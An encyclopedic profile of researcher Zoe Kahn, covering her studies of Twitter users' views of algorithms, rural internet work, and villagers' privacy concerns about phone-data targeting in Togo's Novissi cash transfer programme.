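# Zoe Kahn: Education, Research in Togo, AI Policy Hub Fellowship and Current Post

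## Education, early jobs and first research at Berkeley

Zoe Kahn is a qualitative researcher who studies how people affected by data-driven systems understand them, and how designers and officials could use that understanding. She is best known for interviews in rural Togo, in West Africa, about Novissi, a digital emergency cash transfer programme that used machine learning and mobile phone data to choose recipients. She is a postdoctoral researcher at RC Trust, the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security of the University Alliance Ruhr in Germany.

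RC Trust (2026) announced on 30 January 2026 that Kahn had joined with a PhD from the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. In a March 2026 copy of her website, she still described herself as a seventh-year doctoral candidate, but the website was almost certainly out of date. She entered the programme in 2018, which makes 2024–25 her seventh year, and the same page advertised her job search in that academic year.

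### Before the doctorate

Kahn's name first appeared on a research paper before she started university. *Multi-lifespan information system design in post-conflict societies* (2010) was a conference paper by a group around Batya Friedman, a University of Washington scholar of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. *Multi-lifespan Information System Design in the Aftermath of Genocide*, a longer report by Friedman, Nathan and colleagues from January 2010, lists Kahn's affiliation as Roosevelt High School.

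The project concerned the United Nations tribunal that tried the organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. In autumn 2008 a team recorded 49 video interviews with the tribunal's judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, interpreters and other staff. The following summer the researchers took eleven subtitled clips to Rwanda to find out whether Rwandans wanted the material and how they would use it. They brought it in several forms, including a website, DVDs and printed cards, because few villagers had internet access. Most of the organisations they approached found a use for it.

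That summer, the team wanted visitors to an information centre in Kigali to be able to comment on the clips online. Rwandan colleagues asked for anonymous comments, because people who had to give their names would be afraid to speak frankly. But they also wanted moderators to read every comment before it went up, because a 2008 law made some statements about the genocide a crime and an illegal comment could have shut the forum down.

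Kahn's role in the project is unclear. The ten-person team included a student intern, whom Friedman and colleagues do not name, and one member stayed in the United States. Kahn may have been the intern, and she may have travelled to Rwanda. The project's website, *Multi-lifespan Information System Design*, also lists her as a co-author of a follow-up paper in 2011.

Kahn studied sociology at New York University from 2010 to 2014 and graduated summa cum laude with honours. According to her CV, her undergraduate thesis was about differences between US states in the "collateral consequences" of the criminal justice system, which are legal penalties that follow a conviction on top of the sentence, such as losing the right to vote or to hold certain licences. On her website she describes it as a study of racial inequalities, so she presumably compared states in order to study race. Deirdre Royster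 and Ruth Horowitz co-advised the thesis. In the summer of 2013, Kahn worked as a research assistant at the University of Washington.

Kahn joined Honest Buildings, a New York technology start-up, as a customer success specialist in 2014 and became a product manager there in 2015. From 2016 to 2018 she was a legal assistant at Rekhi & Wolk, a Seattle firm that represents workers in employment disputes. She describes it as a civil rights firm.

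### Advisors, fellowships and teaching

At Berkeley, Kahn had two research co-advisors from quite different traditions. Jenna Burrell, who also chaired her thesis committee, is an ethnographer who studies people by spending time with them where they live and work. *The Field Site as a Network* (Burrell, 2009) addresses the difficulty of choosing where to do fieldwork when the subject spans a large territory or exists partly online. In 2018, the year Kahn arrived, Burrell published *Thinking relationally about digital inequality in rural regions of the U.S*, on a subject the two would soon research together.

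Joshua Blumenstock, the other co-advisor, works on the use of large data sets, including phone records, in poorer countries. He taught Berkeley's course on big data and development, and in 2020 he was principal investigator on a $7,000 grant that he and Kahn received from the Social Science Research Council. Kahn's doctorate used an approach from Burrell's field to examine a kind of system from Blumenstock's. Burrell co-wrote both of Kahn's first two Berkeley papers. Blumenstock was not an author of either, but he co-wrote the later privacy study in Togo.

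The remaining committee members were Deirdre Mulligan, a legal scholar who works on privacy, and Morgan Ames, who wrote *The Charisma Machine* (2019), a book about One Laptop per Child's attempt to improve children's education with cheap computers. Their work was clearly relevant to a thesis on data privacy in a digital aid programme. It is harder to tell how much each of the four members shaped the project, because this account is based on their fields and not on any record of their advice.

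In 2018–19 Kahn held fellowships at three Berkeley centres: the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group (AFOG), the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and the Center for Technology, Society, and Policy. The last also gave a $5,000 grant to a project she co-led. She also worked on homelessness in the San Francisco Bay Area during her first years, according to an SSRC biography.

She taught mostly with members of her committee. She assisted Mulligan with a course on data and human values in 2020 and 2021, the second time as lead assistant, and assisted Ames with a course on the social issues of information in 2021 and 2022. The School of Information gave her its award for outstanding graduate student instructors twice, once for each course. In April 2021 she gave a guest lecture on AI ethics in Blumenstock's course, and in 2024 she co-taught that course with him and Emily Aiken.

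### Twitter users and "the algorithm"

The first of the Berkeley papers, *When Users Control the Algorithms* (2019), came out of AFOG. It criticizes much of the research on algorithmic fairness for treating fairness as a matter of distribution. In such research, a researcher writes down a formal definition, for example that a system should produce similar outcomes for different demographic groups, and then builds or checks the system against it. The people whom the system sorts rarely have a say. Burrell, Kahn, Anne Jonas and Daniel Griffin wanted to know what worried these people, and looked for them on Twitter, where software ranked posts, suggested accounts to follow and helped to enforce the rules.

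From 28 September 2018 to 18 January 2019 they collected 8,875 tweets, from 8,041 accounts, containing the phrase "Twitter algorithm" or a close variant. After reading about a hundred, they drew up ten codes, or thematic labels. They then put the tweets in date order and took the first ten of every hundred, so that no single news event would dominate the sample. They discarded tweets that were no longer public or that they could not understand, which left 718 tweets. Two people coded each tweet independently, and Burrell and Kahn were each the primary coder for half the sample. Agreement between coders, corrected for chance, ranged from 50% to 88% depending on the code.

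A little over half of the tweets were negative about the algorithms, and only 7.6% were positive. Of the tweets that complained of bias, 58% alleged bias against political conservatives. Some users outside the United States objected that American news got too much attention. The researchers doubted that a mathematical proof of fairness would satisfy these users, who distrusted the company and its motives.

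The more original finding is that in 17% of the coded tweets, users were trying to steer the algorithm or telling others how to. Some only wanted to change what they saw themselves, by muting advertisers or following accounts selectively. Others had noticed that the software counted a critical reply as engagement, so condemning a politician's tweet helped spread it. They urged one another to post screenshots instead. Fans of a Korean boy band switched hashtags mid-campaign when the first one failed to trend, and other groups used code words to keep hostile strangers from finding their conversations. Burrell and colleagues called these collective efforts "assembly work", after the legal idea of freedom of assembly.

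Burrell and colleagues spend much of the paper arguing against calling all of this gaming, as a platform might. An algorithm usually measures a stand-in for what it is meant to assess, such as an exam score for college readiness. One definition they use, from the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, is that gaming means changing the stand-in without changing the underlying thing. By this definition, a borrower who pays off debts to improve a credit score has influenced the algorithm without gaming it, because she has become a better risk. Burrell and colleagues add that even gaming can be justified, for instance when people use it to resist surveillance, and that people's dignity depends on having some control over systems that classify them. They conclude that designers should consider control alongside fairness.

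The same techniques serve very different people. Shared blocklists protect users from harassment by a mob, but a mob can also coordinate to report its targets until the platform suspends them. Burrell and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that giving users control can let a company avoid fixing problems it ought to fix itself. They leave open where the line between too much and too little control should fall. It seems to me the hardest part of the question, because a designer who accepts that control is valuable still has to decide whose control to support.

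The percentages need some care because the sample consists of tweets, not people, and anyone who writes about "the Twitter algorithm" probably knows more about the technology than most users do. The researchers declined to treat the frequency of a code as a measure of what users care about most, and they did not test whether any of the strategies worked. The tweets are good evidence that users try to influence these systems and teach one another how, which is enough to support the argument about control. Two teams at Google helped to fund AFOG through a research gift.

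### Work and the internet in the rural West

Kahn was the lead author of the second paper, *A Sociocultural Explanation of Internet-Enabled Work in Rural Regions* (Kahn and Burrell, 2021). It examined how rural workers use the internet in their work, drawing on ethnographic research in three rural places in the Western United States. Kahn and Burrell found two main kinds of online work, which were teleworking and using the internet to market and sell goods and services. Which kind a person did varied with their gender, whether they had moved from a city or came from a rural area, and whether their occupation was white-collar or blue-collar.

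To explain why rural people use the internet differently, Kahn and Burrell looked to the culture of particular kinds of work, including what people in an occupation value and how they are used to doing things. They argued against what researchers call a deficit framing, which attributes the difference to poor connections or a lack of skills. Under that framing, better broadband and training would remove the difference, but neighbours with the same poor connection can use it for quite different things.

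Ranching is the clearest case. Su, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in their *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the article, highlighted its account of white male ranchers, who used little digital technology and did not need it to keep their position. Women did most of the increasingly digital work of managing the farm. The men's low use was therefore not a sign of disadvantage, and the women did not gain power by doing more digital work. Su and colleagues read this as a continuation of patriarchal oppression, which is stronger language than Kahn and Burrell use in their own summary. The editors also stressed how much these remote places depended on cities for customers and for the newcomers who brought their jobs with them. Three field sites can show how such a pattern arises, but not how common it is across the rural United States.

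Kahn's later work has some continuity with these papers. The Twitter paper criticized the fairness debate for leaving out the people whom algorithms classify, and Kahn now describes her research as bringing together people with "lived expertise" and specialists such as data scientists and policymakers. The Twitter users already talked about algorithms unprompted, but for her later work Kahn developed methods that use pictures and stories so that people with low literacy and little formal education could discuss such systems too.

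### The dissertation

On her CV, Kahn gives her thesis topic as "Bridging perspectives: data privacy and social cohesion in digital social protection in rural Togo". Social protection here means public support for people in poverty, such as cash transfers. Its two themes match two papers on the CV, the privacy study and her own manuscript about the people who mediate between villagers and a digital aid programme. Kahn wrote this entry while she was a candidate, so the finished dissertation may have a different title. Its completion date is not established, but the latest news on her website suggests that she was still a candidate in spring 2025, so she probably finished between then and RC Trust's announcement in January 2026.

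## Social impact scenarios and the first interviews in Togo

Novissi, the government programme at the centre of Kahn's dissertation, began on 8 April 2020, about a month after Togo confirmed its first COVID-19 cases. Its name is the Ewé word for solidarity. Lockdown orders had stopped many people from working, and more than half of Togo's roughly eight million inhabitants already lived below the international poverty line. The first phase paid about 510,000 informal workers, such as street vendors and taxi drivers, in and around the capital, Lomé.

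The countryside was poorer, and choosing recipients there was harder. Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. In November 2020 the government extended Novissi to rural areas with GiveDirectly, a non-profit that gives cash to people in poverty. A research team including Joshua Blumenstock, Kahn's co-advisor, built a targeting method that did not need a register.

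### How Novissi chose its rural recipients

The team described the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022). They used a model trained on satellite images to estimate the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo. Features such as metal roofs and good roads tend to indicate wealth. They then averaged the estimates within each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, and the government opened the programme to the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.

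To find the poorest people within those cantons, the team ran a phone survey in September 2020 and used 8,915 responses to estimate how poor each respondent was. They matched the answers to about a thousand measures calculated from the respondents' mobile phone metadata, including how many calls they made, which districts they called from and their mobile money balances. The team then trained a machine-learning model to predict poverty from phone use and applied it to every subscriber in the country. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, a summary from January 2021, people in the 100 cantons had priority if the model estimated their consumption at less than $1.25 a day. The government received a list of eligible people but never saw the phone records or the poverty estimates.

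Villagers registered by dialling into a text menu that worked on basic phones and entering the number of a voter ID from an eligible canton. Each SIM card could register only one voter ID. Payments went to a mobile money account tied to the phone number. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock, 2021) reports that women received about $14.40 a month and men about $12.34, for five months.

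Published totals differ because the programme grew. The first rural phase covered 100 cantons and had money for about 57,000 people. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a 2026 summary from a poverty research centre, puts the eventual number of rural recipients at 138,500. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) lists 200 eligible cantons, which presumably includes a later extension. The accuracy results for the rural programme are for the original 100 cantons.

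Aiken, Bellue and colleagues found that in those cantons the phone-based method had an exclusion error of 53%, meaning that it missed 53% of the poorest 29% of subscribers. The threshold was 29% because the budget could cover that share of registrants. The other methods available to the government at the time missed between 59% and 78%, and the original rule, based on informal occupations, missed the most.

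The article's headline figure is a 4–21% relative reduction in exclusion errors compared with targeting by place alone, a range that covers both the actual rural programme and a simulated nationwide one. For the rural programme, the published error rates imply a reduction of about 13–21%. In the national simulation, the phone method made 9–35% more exclusion errors than methods that depend on a register, which Togo lacked. An earlier summary from Innovations for Poverty Action gave a preliminary estimate that the phone method would reach nearly 2.5 times as many of the poorest people as occupation-based targeting. In the *Nature* article the ratio is a little over two.

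All of these error rates leave out people without phones. In 2018–19 only 33% of rural women owned one, compared with 71% of rural men. About 40% of the people eligible to register tried to, and more than a quarter of those who tried failed. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge these barriers. They also checked whether the model wrongly excluded women or particular ethnic groups more often than others, and found only small differences. Kahn's Twitter paper had called this kind of distributional fairness test too narrow.

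### The grant and the method

Kahn joined through a grant, awarded by the SSRC in autumn 2020, for research on the social effects of the system that Blumenstock's team had built. According to its description, the project would examine how predictive algorithms might affect privacy, physical safety and economic justice, and whom they might leave out. The SSRC's project page lists both Kahn and Blumenstock as principal investigators, while her CV lists only him in that role. The SSRC's *Call for Proposals* required applicants to hold a PhD, which may explain the wording on the CV. It also called for research that could be done remotely and for at least one essay on Items, the council's online forum.

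Blumenstock helped lead both the design of the system and the study of its possible harms, so the project was not an independent audit. His role in both gave Kahn close knowledge of how the system worked and direct access to the people who could change it.

The resulting SSRC essay introduces social impact scenarios. A scenario is a story of four to seven paragraphs about how a particular technical system could affect a particular community. It can describe a benefit, such as less hunger, or a harm, such as worse ethnic tension. Researchers first interview people the system affects, looking for concerns and trade-offs that its designers may not have foreseen. They turn these into a story with enough local detail to be believable and explore its themes in further interviews. They also give the story to engineers and officials, who can use it to question their own assumptions.

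Kahn and Blumenstock almost certainly wrote the essay together. SSRC has author pages for both of them on Items, and the essay describes the project for which they held the grant. It probably appeared between October 2021 and March 2022. It cites a paper from October 2021 and refers to the targeting study, which *Nature* published in March 2022, as a 2021 working paper.

### What the first interviews found

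The first scenario drew on five pilot interviews with people in Togo, each lasting one to three hours. The interviewers asked about data privacy and how people thought the programme decided who was eligible. By the time of the essay, they had done 15 more interviews with rural people in the same format. Kahn and colleagues later reported 16 pilot phone interviews between January and May 2021, and the two counts are hard to reconcile.

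The essay traces three problems to the design's assumption that each person has their own phone. The designers knew, however, that people shared phones, and they let several SIM cards register through the same handset. Innovations for Poverty Action even suggested that a person without a phone could buy a SIM card and borrow a neighbour's phone to register. But the model estimated poverty from a SIM card's past use, and a new card had no usage records. The more important assumption was that the records of one SIM card describe one person.

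When asked whether it would be "alright" to use their mobile money balance to decide eligibility, several interviewees said no, because some of the money in their accounts belonged to other people. One woman had been keeping money for an elder who had no phone. Her balance would have made her look richer than she was, and the elder would have been missing from the data.

Some applicants also misunderstood whose payment it was. A young person with a SIM card but no voter ID would register together with an elder who had a voter ID but no SIM card. Both believed the money was the elder's because they thought eligibility was based on the voter ID, but the model had estimated poverty from the young person's phone use. According to the essay, the young person missed a chance to receive aid. This is only partly true, since someone without a voter ID could not have registered alone. The young person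 did lose the use of that SIM card for a later registration, because each card could be registered with only one voter ID.

Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock describe a similar mismatch within marriages. In households with one phone, the husband often owned the phone and the SIM card but registered his wife's voter ID, because women received larger payments. The programme's records would show a female recipient whose poverty estimate came from her husband's phone.

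### The case of the pooled money

The remaining finding came from one woman, who said people in her community often pooled money in a single mobile money account to help a sick neighbour pay for treatment. She said she might hesitate or refuse to help in this way if the balance of her own account decided whether she got aid.

Suppose a villager falls ill and ten neighbours send money to this woman's account. Her balance and the number of payments she receives both rise. The model uses patterns like these to predict wealth or poverty, so it may now place her above the cutoff, and she would lose about $72 over five months. If she expects this, it is safer for her to refuse to hold the money. The person who then loses most is the sick villager, who may never have registered for Novissi or even owned a phone.

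A test of targeting accuracy would not detect any of this. An exclusion error is a poor person wrongly left out of the programme, and the neighbour's loss is a different kind of harm. If the woman refuses to hold other people's money, her balance becomes a better guide to her own wealth, so the model's measured accuracy could improve while the community's way of paying for health care gets worse. This is the best argument for the scenarios, because a designer who looked only at error rates would have no reason to suspect a problem.

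In practice, a temporary balance may have made little difference to most people's estimates. The model did use balances, and mobile money was among its more important sources of information, but location mattered more. Estimates based only on where people made calls had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey's measure of poverty, compared with 0.41 for the full set of data. Nobody could have changed their behaviour in time to affect the first rural phase, because the model used records from March to September 2020, before registration opened. The risk would come with repeated use, once people had learned or guessed what counted. Even then, a rumour that balances count could be enough to make people refuse, so the woman's worry applies whatever the model's actual weights.

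The designers could respond by leaving balances out of the model, which would make it somewhat less accurate, or by explaining to villagers what the model uses. But villagers might then change their phone use to look poorer.

### Phone sharing in the network's records

Interviews with five or twenty people can show that a practice exists and how it might interact with the system, but not how common it is, even when "several" interviewees mention it. The pooled-money case rests on what one person said she might do. The 16 pilot interviewees Kahn and colleagues describe came from earlier phone surveys, so people who could not be reached by phone, who were most at risk of exclusion, had little chance of taking part.

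Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock also studied phone sharing, using records of 1.5 billion calls and texts from the whole Togolese network. They counted a SIM card as shared if it was active in more than one SIM slot within a month. In October 2020, just before the rural payments began, 22% of SIM cards were shared by this definition. The share was 33% among cards that later registered for Novissi, and rural cards moved between slots considerably more often than urban ones.

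But the network records cannot show when several people use the same SIM card in the same phone, which is the kind of sharing the interviews were mostly about. An account that holds an elder's savings looks like any other in the data. Aiken and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a probable lower bound. Some error inflates the figures, since a person who moved a card between two slots of one phone would count as sharing. The study supports the essay's premise but does not measure any of the three problems.

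It does show that the payments themselves changed how people used phones. The programme did not have enough money to pay every eligible person at once, so it chose at random who would be paid first and who would wait until the following year. In January 2021, SIM cards in the group already receiving money were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be shared than those in the group still waiting. The effect is small, but the comparison was randomised and covered more than 40,000 SIM cards, so it is good evidence for Kahn's general point that an aid programme can change the social habits its data depend on. It is unknown whether the programme made anyone less willing to pool money.

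### Use of the scenarios

There is no evidence that a social impact scenario has changed the design of Novissi or any other system. The rural phase was already running when the pilot phone interviews began in January 2021, so the scenarios came too late to influence its original design. The essay includes a promise to develop and evaluate the method, but neither Kahn's CV nor her website lists a paper evaluating it. J-PAL's summary describes how GiveDirectly and governments adapted the targeting approach for Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but does not mention the scenarios. Informal influence is possible, since Kahn worked with the designers and commented on the team's January 2021 summary. She also presented the "unanticipated dynamics" in Novissi's design to a Stanford class on working with data three times in 2022 and 2023.

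Kahn and Blumenstock hoped to try a similar approach in an unnamed San Francisco Bay Area county that was starting to use data to allocate housing and services to homeless people. Each scenario is specific to one system and one community, so the stories from Togo would have been of little use there, and the county would have needed its own interviews. The essay describes this work as exploratory, and no published results are known. SSRC's *Announcing the Recipients of the Just Tech Covid-19 Rapid-Response Grants* mentions the Togo study alongside a project on moving homeless people into San Francisco hotels, which appears to be separate from the county work.

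## What villagers in Togo said about data privacy

The pilot phone interviews led to Kahn's main study in Togo, *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, published in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* in 2025. Kahn and colleagues asked people in rural villages how they felt about others seeing their mobile phone metadata, which does not include what people say or write. The villagers worried mainly about what spouses, relatives and neighbours might learn, and much less about the government.

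Kahn and colleagues call people "experiential experts" if they know a situation from living through it or from being close to someone who does. Domain experts, such as privacy scholars, know it from professional or academic study. The term "experiential expert" comes from a 2019 article by Meg Young, Lassana Magassa and Batya Friedman, whose Rwanda project Kahn had worked on as a high school student. Kahn and colleagues prefer it to "impacted people" because it presents villagers' knowledge as expertise. They knew of only one earlier study in which researchers asked people outside the field about phone metadata, and its participants were university professionals in Wales.

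### The researchers and the villages

Meyebinesso Farida Carelle Pere, an independent Togolese researcher, was the second author. She made sure the team respected local norms when approaching villages, checked that the team's pictures made sense to people there, and spot-checked translations from French and Ewé. She also guided how the team interpreted the interviews. Aiken, who finished her Berkeley doctorate in 2024, and Blumenstock had helped build Novissi's phone-based targeting method. Nitin Kohli, of Berkeley's Center for Effective Global Action, works on mathematical methods for protecting data privacy.

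The team spoke to 124 people between January 2021 and April 2023. It interviewed 16 by phone, 20 during two weeks of pilot fieldwork in December 2022, and 88 during seven weeks in three villages in early 2023. Fifty-six of those 88 discussed Novissi and digital aid, and the other 32 discussed privacy. The findings come from these 32 people. Nineteen of them were farmers, and none had attended high school. Fifteen had received money from Novissi, 13 had registered without receiving any, and four had never registered.

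The villages had different experiences of the programme. Around 37% of eligible voters had registered in a mostly Kabyé-speaking village in the north, but fewer than 1% in a mostly Ewé-speaking one in the south. The third village was in Soudou, a canton where every registered voter had qualified for a single payment in July 2020, so phone data was not used to choose recipients. The team picked Soudou for this contrast, but found that people there thought about privacy no differently.

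### Why the method changed twice

In the phone interviews, the team asked how people would feel if the government, researchers, charities or companies had their mobile money balance or a record of their calls. Many participants talked at length about Novissi but struggled with these questions because they did not know what phone companies record. Some assumed the records included the content of their calls. Others were confused about how precisely the records showed where they had been. The only location in the records is that of the phone mast that handled a call or payment.

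The researchers made pictures to represent mobile money, call, text message and location data. They printed the pictures on card and laminated them so that people could pick them up and move them around. For location, they used the map of Togo commonly used in schools. They drew basic phones because few villagers had smartphones.

The pictures worked, but when the team then asked people during the pilot fieldwork how they would and would not like others to use the data, many could not imagine any use, good or bad. Kahn and colleagues concluded that these questions suited policy or privacy specialists better than villagers. They began the main fieldwork with what people in the village kept private and from whom, a subject that participants knew far more about than the researchers did.

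All 32 participants answered these opening questions. Fifteen went on to discuss the pictures, and 13 of those also heard four scenarios, or short stories, about how the government might use phone data. Fewer people did the later parts because many had stopped work to be interviewed and had limited time. The team also found that answers to the narrower questions soon became repetitive.

Interpreters spent two to five hours going over each interview guide with the team. They learned, for example, to say that a phone company "recorded" data rather than "knew" it, because "knew" might have made people imagine an employee looking through their records.

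### What people hid, and from whom

People most often wanted to hide their finances. The table shows how many people raised each theme, first when discussing private information in general and then when discussing phone metadata.

| Theme | General privacy (32 people) | Phone metadata (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 14 | 4 |
| Jealousy | 9 | 6 |
| Loss of autonomy | 6 | 11 |
| Less worry about distant bodies such as the government | 7 | 11 |

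Villagers felt shame about hard times and feared jealousy when things went well. A 38-year-old woman, whom Kahn and colleagues call Abide, once could not feed her family for three days and told only her brother-in-law. If her relatives had known, she said, they might have told her to leave her husband. One man planned to buy land and build a house before telling his in-laws, because he thought envious people might try to ruin the plan. Several participants feared that a jealous neighbour would use witchcraft against them.

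Villagers' concerns about autonomy were mostly about who controlled money within a marriage. A 42-year-old woman said that if she told her husband she had made a profit of 1,500 francs from her business, he would ask for 1,000. Men had similar fears. One worried that his wife would take his savings and leave, as a friend's wife had recently done.

Many of the same people did not mind the government knowing. Abide said she would feel no shame, because officials were not there to gossip about her and might send help. A man called Soumbalo said the government "can't envy me". The government's distance protected these people, but privacy scholars usually treat distance as part of the problem because it comes with power that ordinary people cannot check.

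Mobile money records seemed the most sensitive part of the metadata because they showed finances directly. Calls and locations mattered less, unless someone could use them to guess at wealth. Frequent travel, for instance, might suggest a trader was doing well. Soumbalo said mobile money transfers would reveal an affair to his wife, but a list of calls would not, because she would not know what he had talked about. Four of the 15 were pleased to learn the records existed, because the records could settle arguments over whether someone had sent money.

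These counts are minimums because the team counted a theme only when a person brought it up. The 25 people not included in the "less worry" figure in the first column may not have been worried about the government. The second column is better evidence on this point, although it comes from only 15 people. Concern about autonomy probably rose because a picture of a mobile money account made people think about who else wanted the money.

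One participant, Djidula, aged 60, did talk about phones much as a surveillance scholar might. He compared the phone to a father who tells his children what to do, and said that a person with a phone "has nowhere to hide". He added that in the old days a man could hide money so well that nobody found it until he died.

### Surveillance and the four scenarios

Domain experts have different worries from the villagers. An analyst can often work out whose phone records they are looking at, even without names, because people's movements are so distinctive. Phone companies often share records without asking their customers, and many poorer countries have no specific law on the matter. Experts also worry about "function creep", in which a government obtains data for a good purpose and later uses it for a bad one, such as finding dissidents. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty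 Maps* (2026) repeats that removing identifiers does not prevent re-identification, and that a phone company's permission is not the same as its customers' consent.

Kahn and colleagues wrote the four scenarios to find out whether villagers who never mentioned surveillance had no objection to it or had not thought of it. They drew these scenarios from the academic debate, whereas Kahn's social impact scenarios came from interviews. Interviewers read the four scenarios aloud in random order. Reading aloud suited the villages because, as Pere had told the team, oral storytelling was still common there.

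In two of the scenarios, the government uses phone records to identify the poorest people. It gives them money in one and forces them to work in the other. In the other two scenarios, it infers who practises a religion from whether they use their phones during prayers or services. It uses this information to avoid calling at those times in one, and to punish people who do not practise in the other. The inference is realistic, and Blumenstock had co-written a study that measured religious observance in Afghanistan from behaviour.

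All 13 people approved of the helpful uses and rejected the harmful ones. One woman called the forced labour a kind of slavery coming back to Togo. Ten of the 13 also doubted that phone data would be accurate. For example, the money in an account might belong to someone else, as the pilot interviewees had pointed out. When asked about any other concerns with the helpful uses, they said they had none.

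This result is less informative than it looks. Each scenario stated what the government intended and what happened, so participants mainly had to decide whether forced labour and religious punishment were wrong. No scenario had the government collect data to pay poor people and then use it against them, so nobody had to say whether the money was worth that risk, which is the choice that function creep presents. Kahn and colleagues do not raise this objection, but they acknowledge a related limit. They did not tell participants how likely each use was or ask how likely they thought it was, and they accept that this could have affected how strongly people felt. Villagers and domain experts seem to agree on what counts as abuse and may differ mostly in how much they expect it.

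### What designers could do

Villagers and domain experts each notice harms that the other group misses, so Kahn and colleagues do not try to settle which group is right. Some reformers, for example, want to take control of data away from companies and governments and give it to communities. A designer who listened only to domain experts might hand a village's phone records to its elder. For the people in this study, that would be close to the worst outcome, because it would reveal their finances to someone who knew them. But listening only to the villagers might lead a designer to leave the data with the government and the phone companies, with no protection against misuse.

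The proposed compromise is to store data locally under strict rules about who in the community can see it, and to set dates after which collection and sharing must stop. For aid programmes, Kahn and colleagues suggest similar time limits, along with phone menus that do not reveal who is receiving aid, because relatives and neighbours often share a handset. They also suggest pictures so that people who cannot read can register without help. They present these as first ideas and did not build or test any of them.

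Their explanation for the disagreement is less convincing. They attribute it partly to different expertise and partly to culture, with a Western view of privacy as individual and a non-Western view of it as relational. Yet they chose the term "experiential expert" partly to avoid dividing the world into Western and non-Western. They also cite American research on location-tracking apps, in which security experts worried about companies and governments while women worried about violent partners. Since a similar split appeared there without the cultural difference, expertise and circumstances may explain most of the disagreement.

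### How far the conclusion holds

Participants often mistook the researchers for Novissi staff, at least at first. The team had told villages that the study would not affect anyone's aid, and it generally left Novissi out of the privacy questions. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the confusion may partly explain why people talked so much about poverty and saw the government as a source of help, but they do not think it changes their overall conclusions. That seems too confident, because hope of aid could easily make people speak well of a government that might soon pay them, though it probably wouldn't lead them to invent a fear of their in-laws.

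The study does not address two other objections. The first is that Aiken and Blumenstock designed the targeting method, so a finding that villagers trust the government with phone data is convenient for them. Several facts count against serious bias. Kahn led the study, Pere guided the interpretation, and the themes came from what participants said unprompted. The article also includes villagers' doubts about accuracy and calls for limits on government access. Still, Aiken and Blumenstock's connection to the method is relevant when weighing the finding.

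Second, people may have been afraid to criticise the government. The Gnassingbé family has ruled Togo since 1967, the interviews often took place in public, and a village development committee had helped recruit the participants. The team let people choose where to talk, partly because Pere had warned that a private meeting could look secretive. It also offered everyone an off-the-record conversation, so that anyone who did not want to take part could appear to do so, but nobody accepted. The offer protected people from pressure to participate, but those who agreed to an interview could still feel pressure to give acceptable answers.

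The committees later read a French translation of the draft and discussed it with the researchers by phone. Their review was a useful check on the draft's account of village life, but a weaker check on its account of attitudes to authority, because committee members hold official roles.

Politics could matter too. Kahn and colleagues did not ask about political views, but they note that support for the government tends to follow ethnicity and region. Of the 88 people in the main fieldwork, 46 were Kabyé, the ruling family's ethnic group. The team saw no difference between ethnic groups or regions in how people felt about the government having data, which is some evidence against a political explanation. With 32 people, though, the team could have detected only a large difference.

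A study in Kenya supports the finding about people nearby. *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services* (2024) covers customers who deposit and withdraw cash through local agents. Almost all were uncomfortable with agents seeing their data, while only a few worried about the companies that ran the service. The study is weaker evidence for the other half of the conclusion because those companies are not governments.

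GiveDirectly, the charity that worked on Novissi, heard similar concerns from its own recipients. *GiveDirectly's approach to responsible AI/ML* (Lummis, Luk and Ramprasad, 2024) describes interviews with 50 adults in Malawi and Kenya. Almost all trusted the charity with their phone data, but many feared that the data would reach people in their community who might harm them. In a January 2025 article, *How to explain AI/ML across the digital divide*, GiveDirectly adds that some recipients distrusted certain government bodies, and that the desire for aid may have influenced people's trust in the charity. Kahn advised on the 2024 framework, so this support is not fully independent.

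Villagers' fear of exposure to neighbours and family is therefore well established, but it is much less certain that they trust their government with phone data.

### The paper on human intermediaries

Kahn is also the sole author of "Digital Social Protection and Social Cohesion: The Role of Human Intermediaries in Rural Togo". Social cohesion broadly means how much people trust and cooperate with one another. The paper is presumably based mainly on the 56 interviews about Novissi and digital aid. Kahn listed it as submitted in 2025, and no published version is known as of December 2026, so its findings are not public.

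Cina Lawson, the minister behind the Novissi programme, wanted people to receive the money "directly, with no intermediaries", as she put it in Devex's *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives*. But some villagers needed another person's phone or SIM card to register.

Tweneboah, Munyendo and Zou found in *No, I Can't Be a Security Personnel on Your Phone* that people in rural Ghana who relied on intermediaries kept quiet about their privacy concerns to protect the relationship and keep getting help. If the same is true in Togo, an aid programme that pays people by phone could reveal their poverty to the neighbour who helps them apply, even if it hides it from officials in the capital.

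### The pictures in Malawi and the 2024 grant

The pictures from Togo have since influenced the work of the aid organisation GiveDirectly. It had been explaining its phone-based targeting to recipients with a list of facts, but even young city people who were used to technology needed several long explanations. In October 2024, Kahn spent three days in Malawi testing alternatives with GiveDirectly's local team.

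On the first day they used the facts with pictures adapted from Togo. The pictures helped, but not enough. On the second day they added short stories with local details, which worked better than the facts even without pictures. On the third day they tried a spoken version, because the charity cannot always show pictures when it responds to a crisis from a distance.

The final script compares John, who rarely uses his phone and buys little airtime, with Mary, who often makes long-distance calls, and explains that John might qualify for aid. Households are then asked for permission to use six months of phone records. Those that refuse can still qualify through a home visit, which makes consent more meaningful than if refusing meant losing the chance of aid. The script also states that the information will remain confidential, but it does not specifically promise to keep it from neighbours,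 whom recipients most feared would find out.

GiveDirectly published no comprehension scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It accepts that some people will still not understand, and worries that a more detailed explanation would make fraud easier. The new script changed only how the charity explains its targeting.

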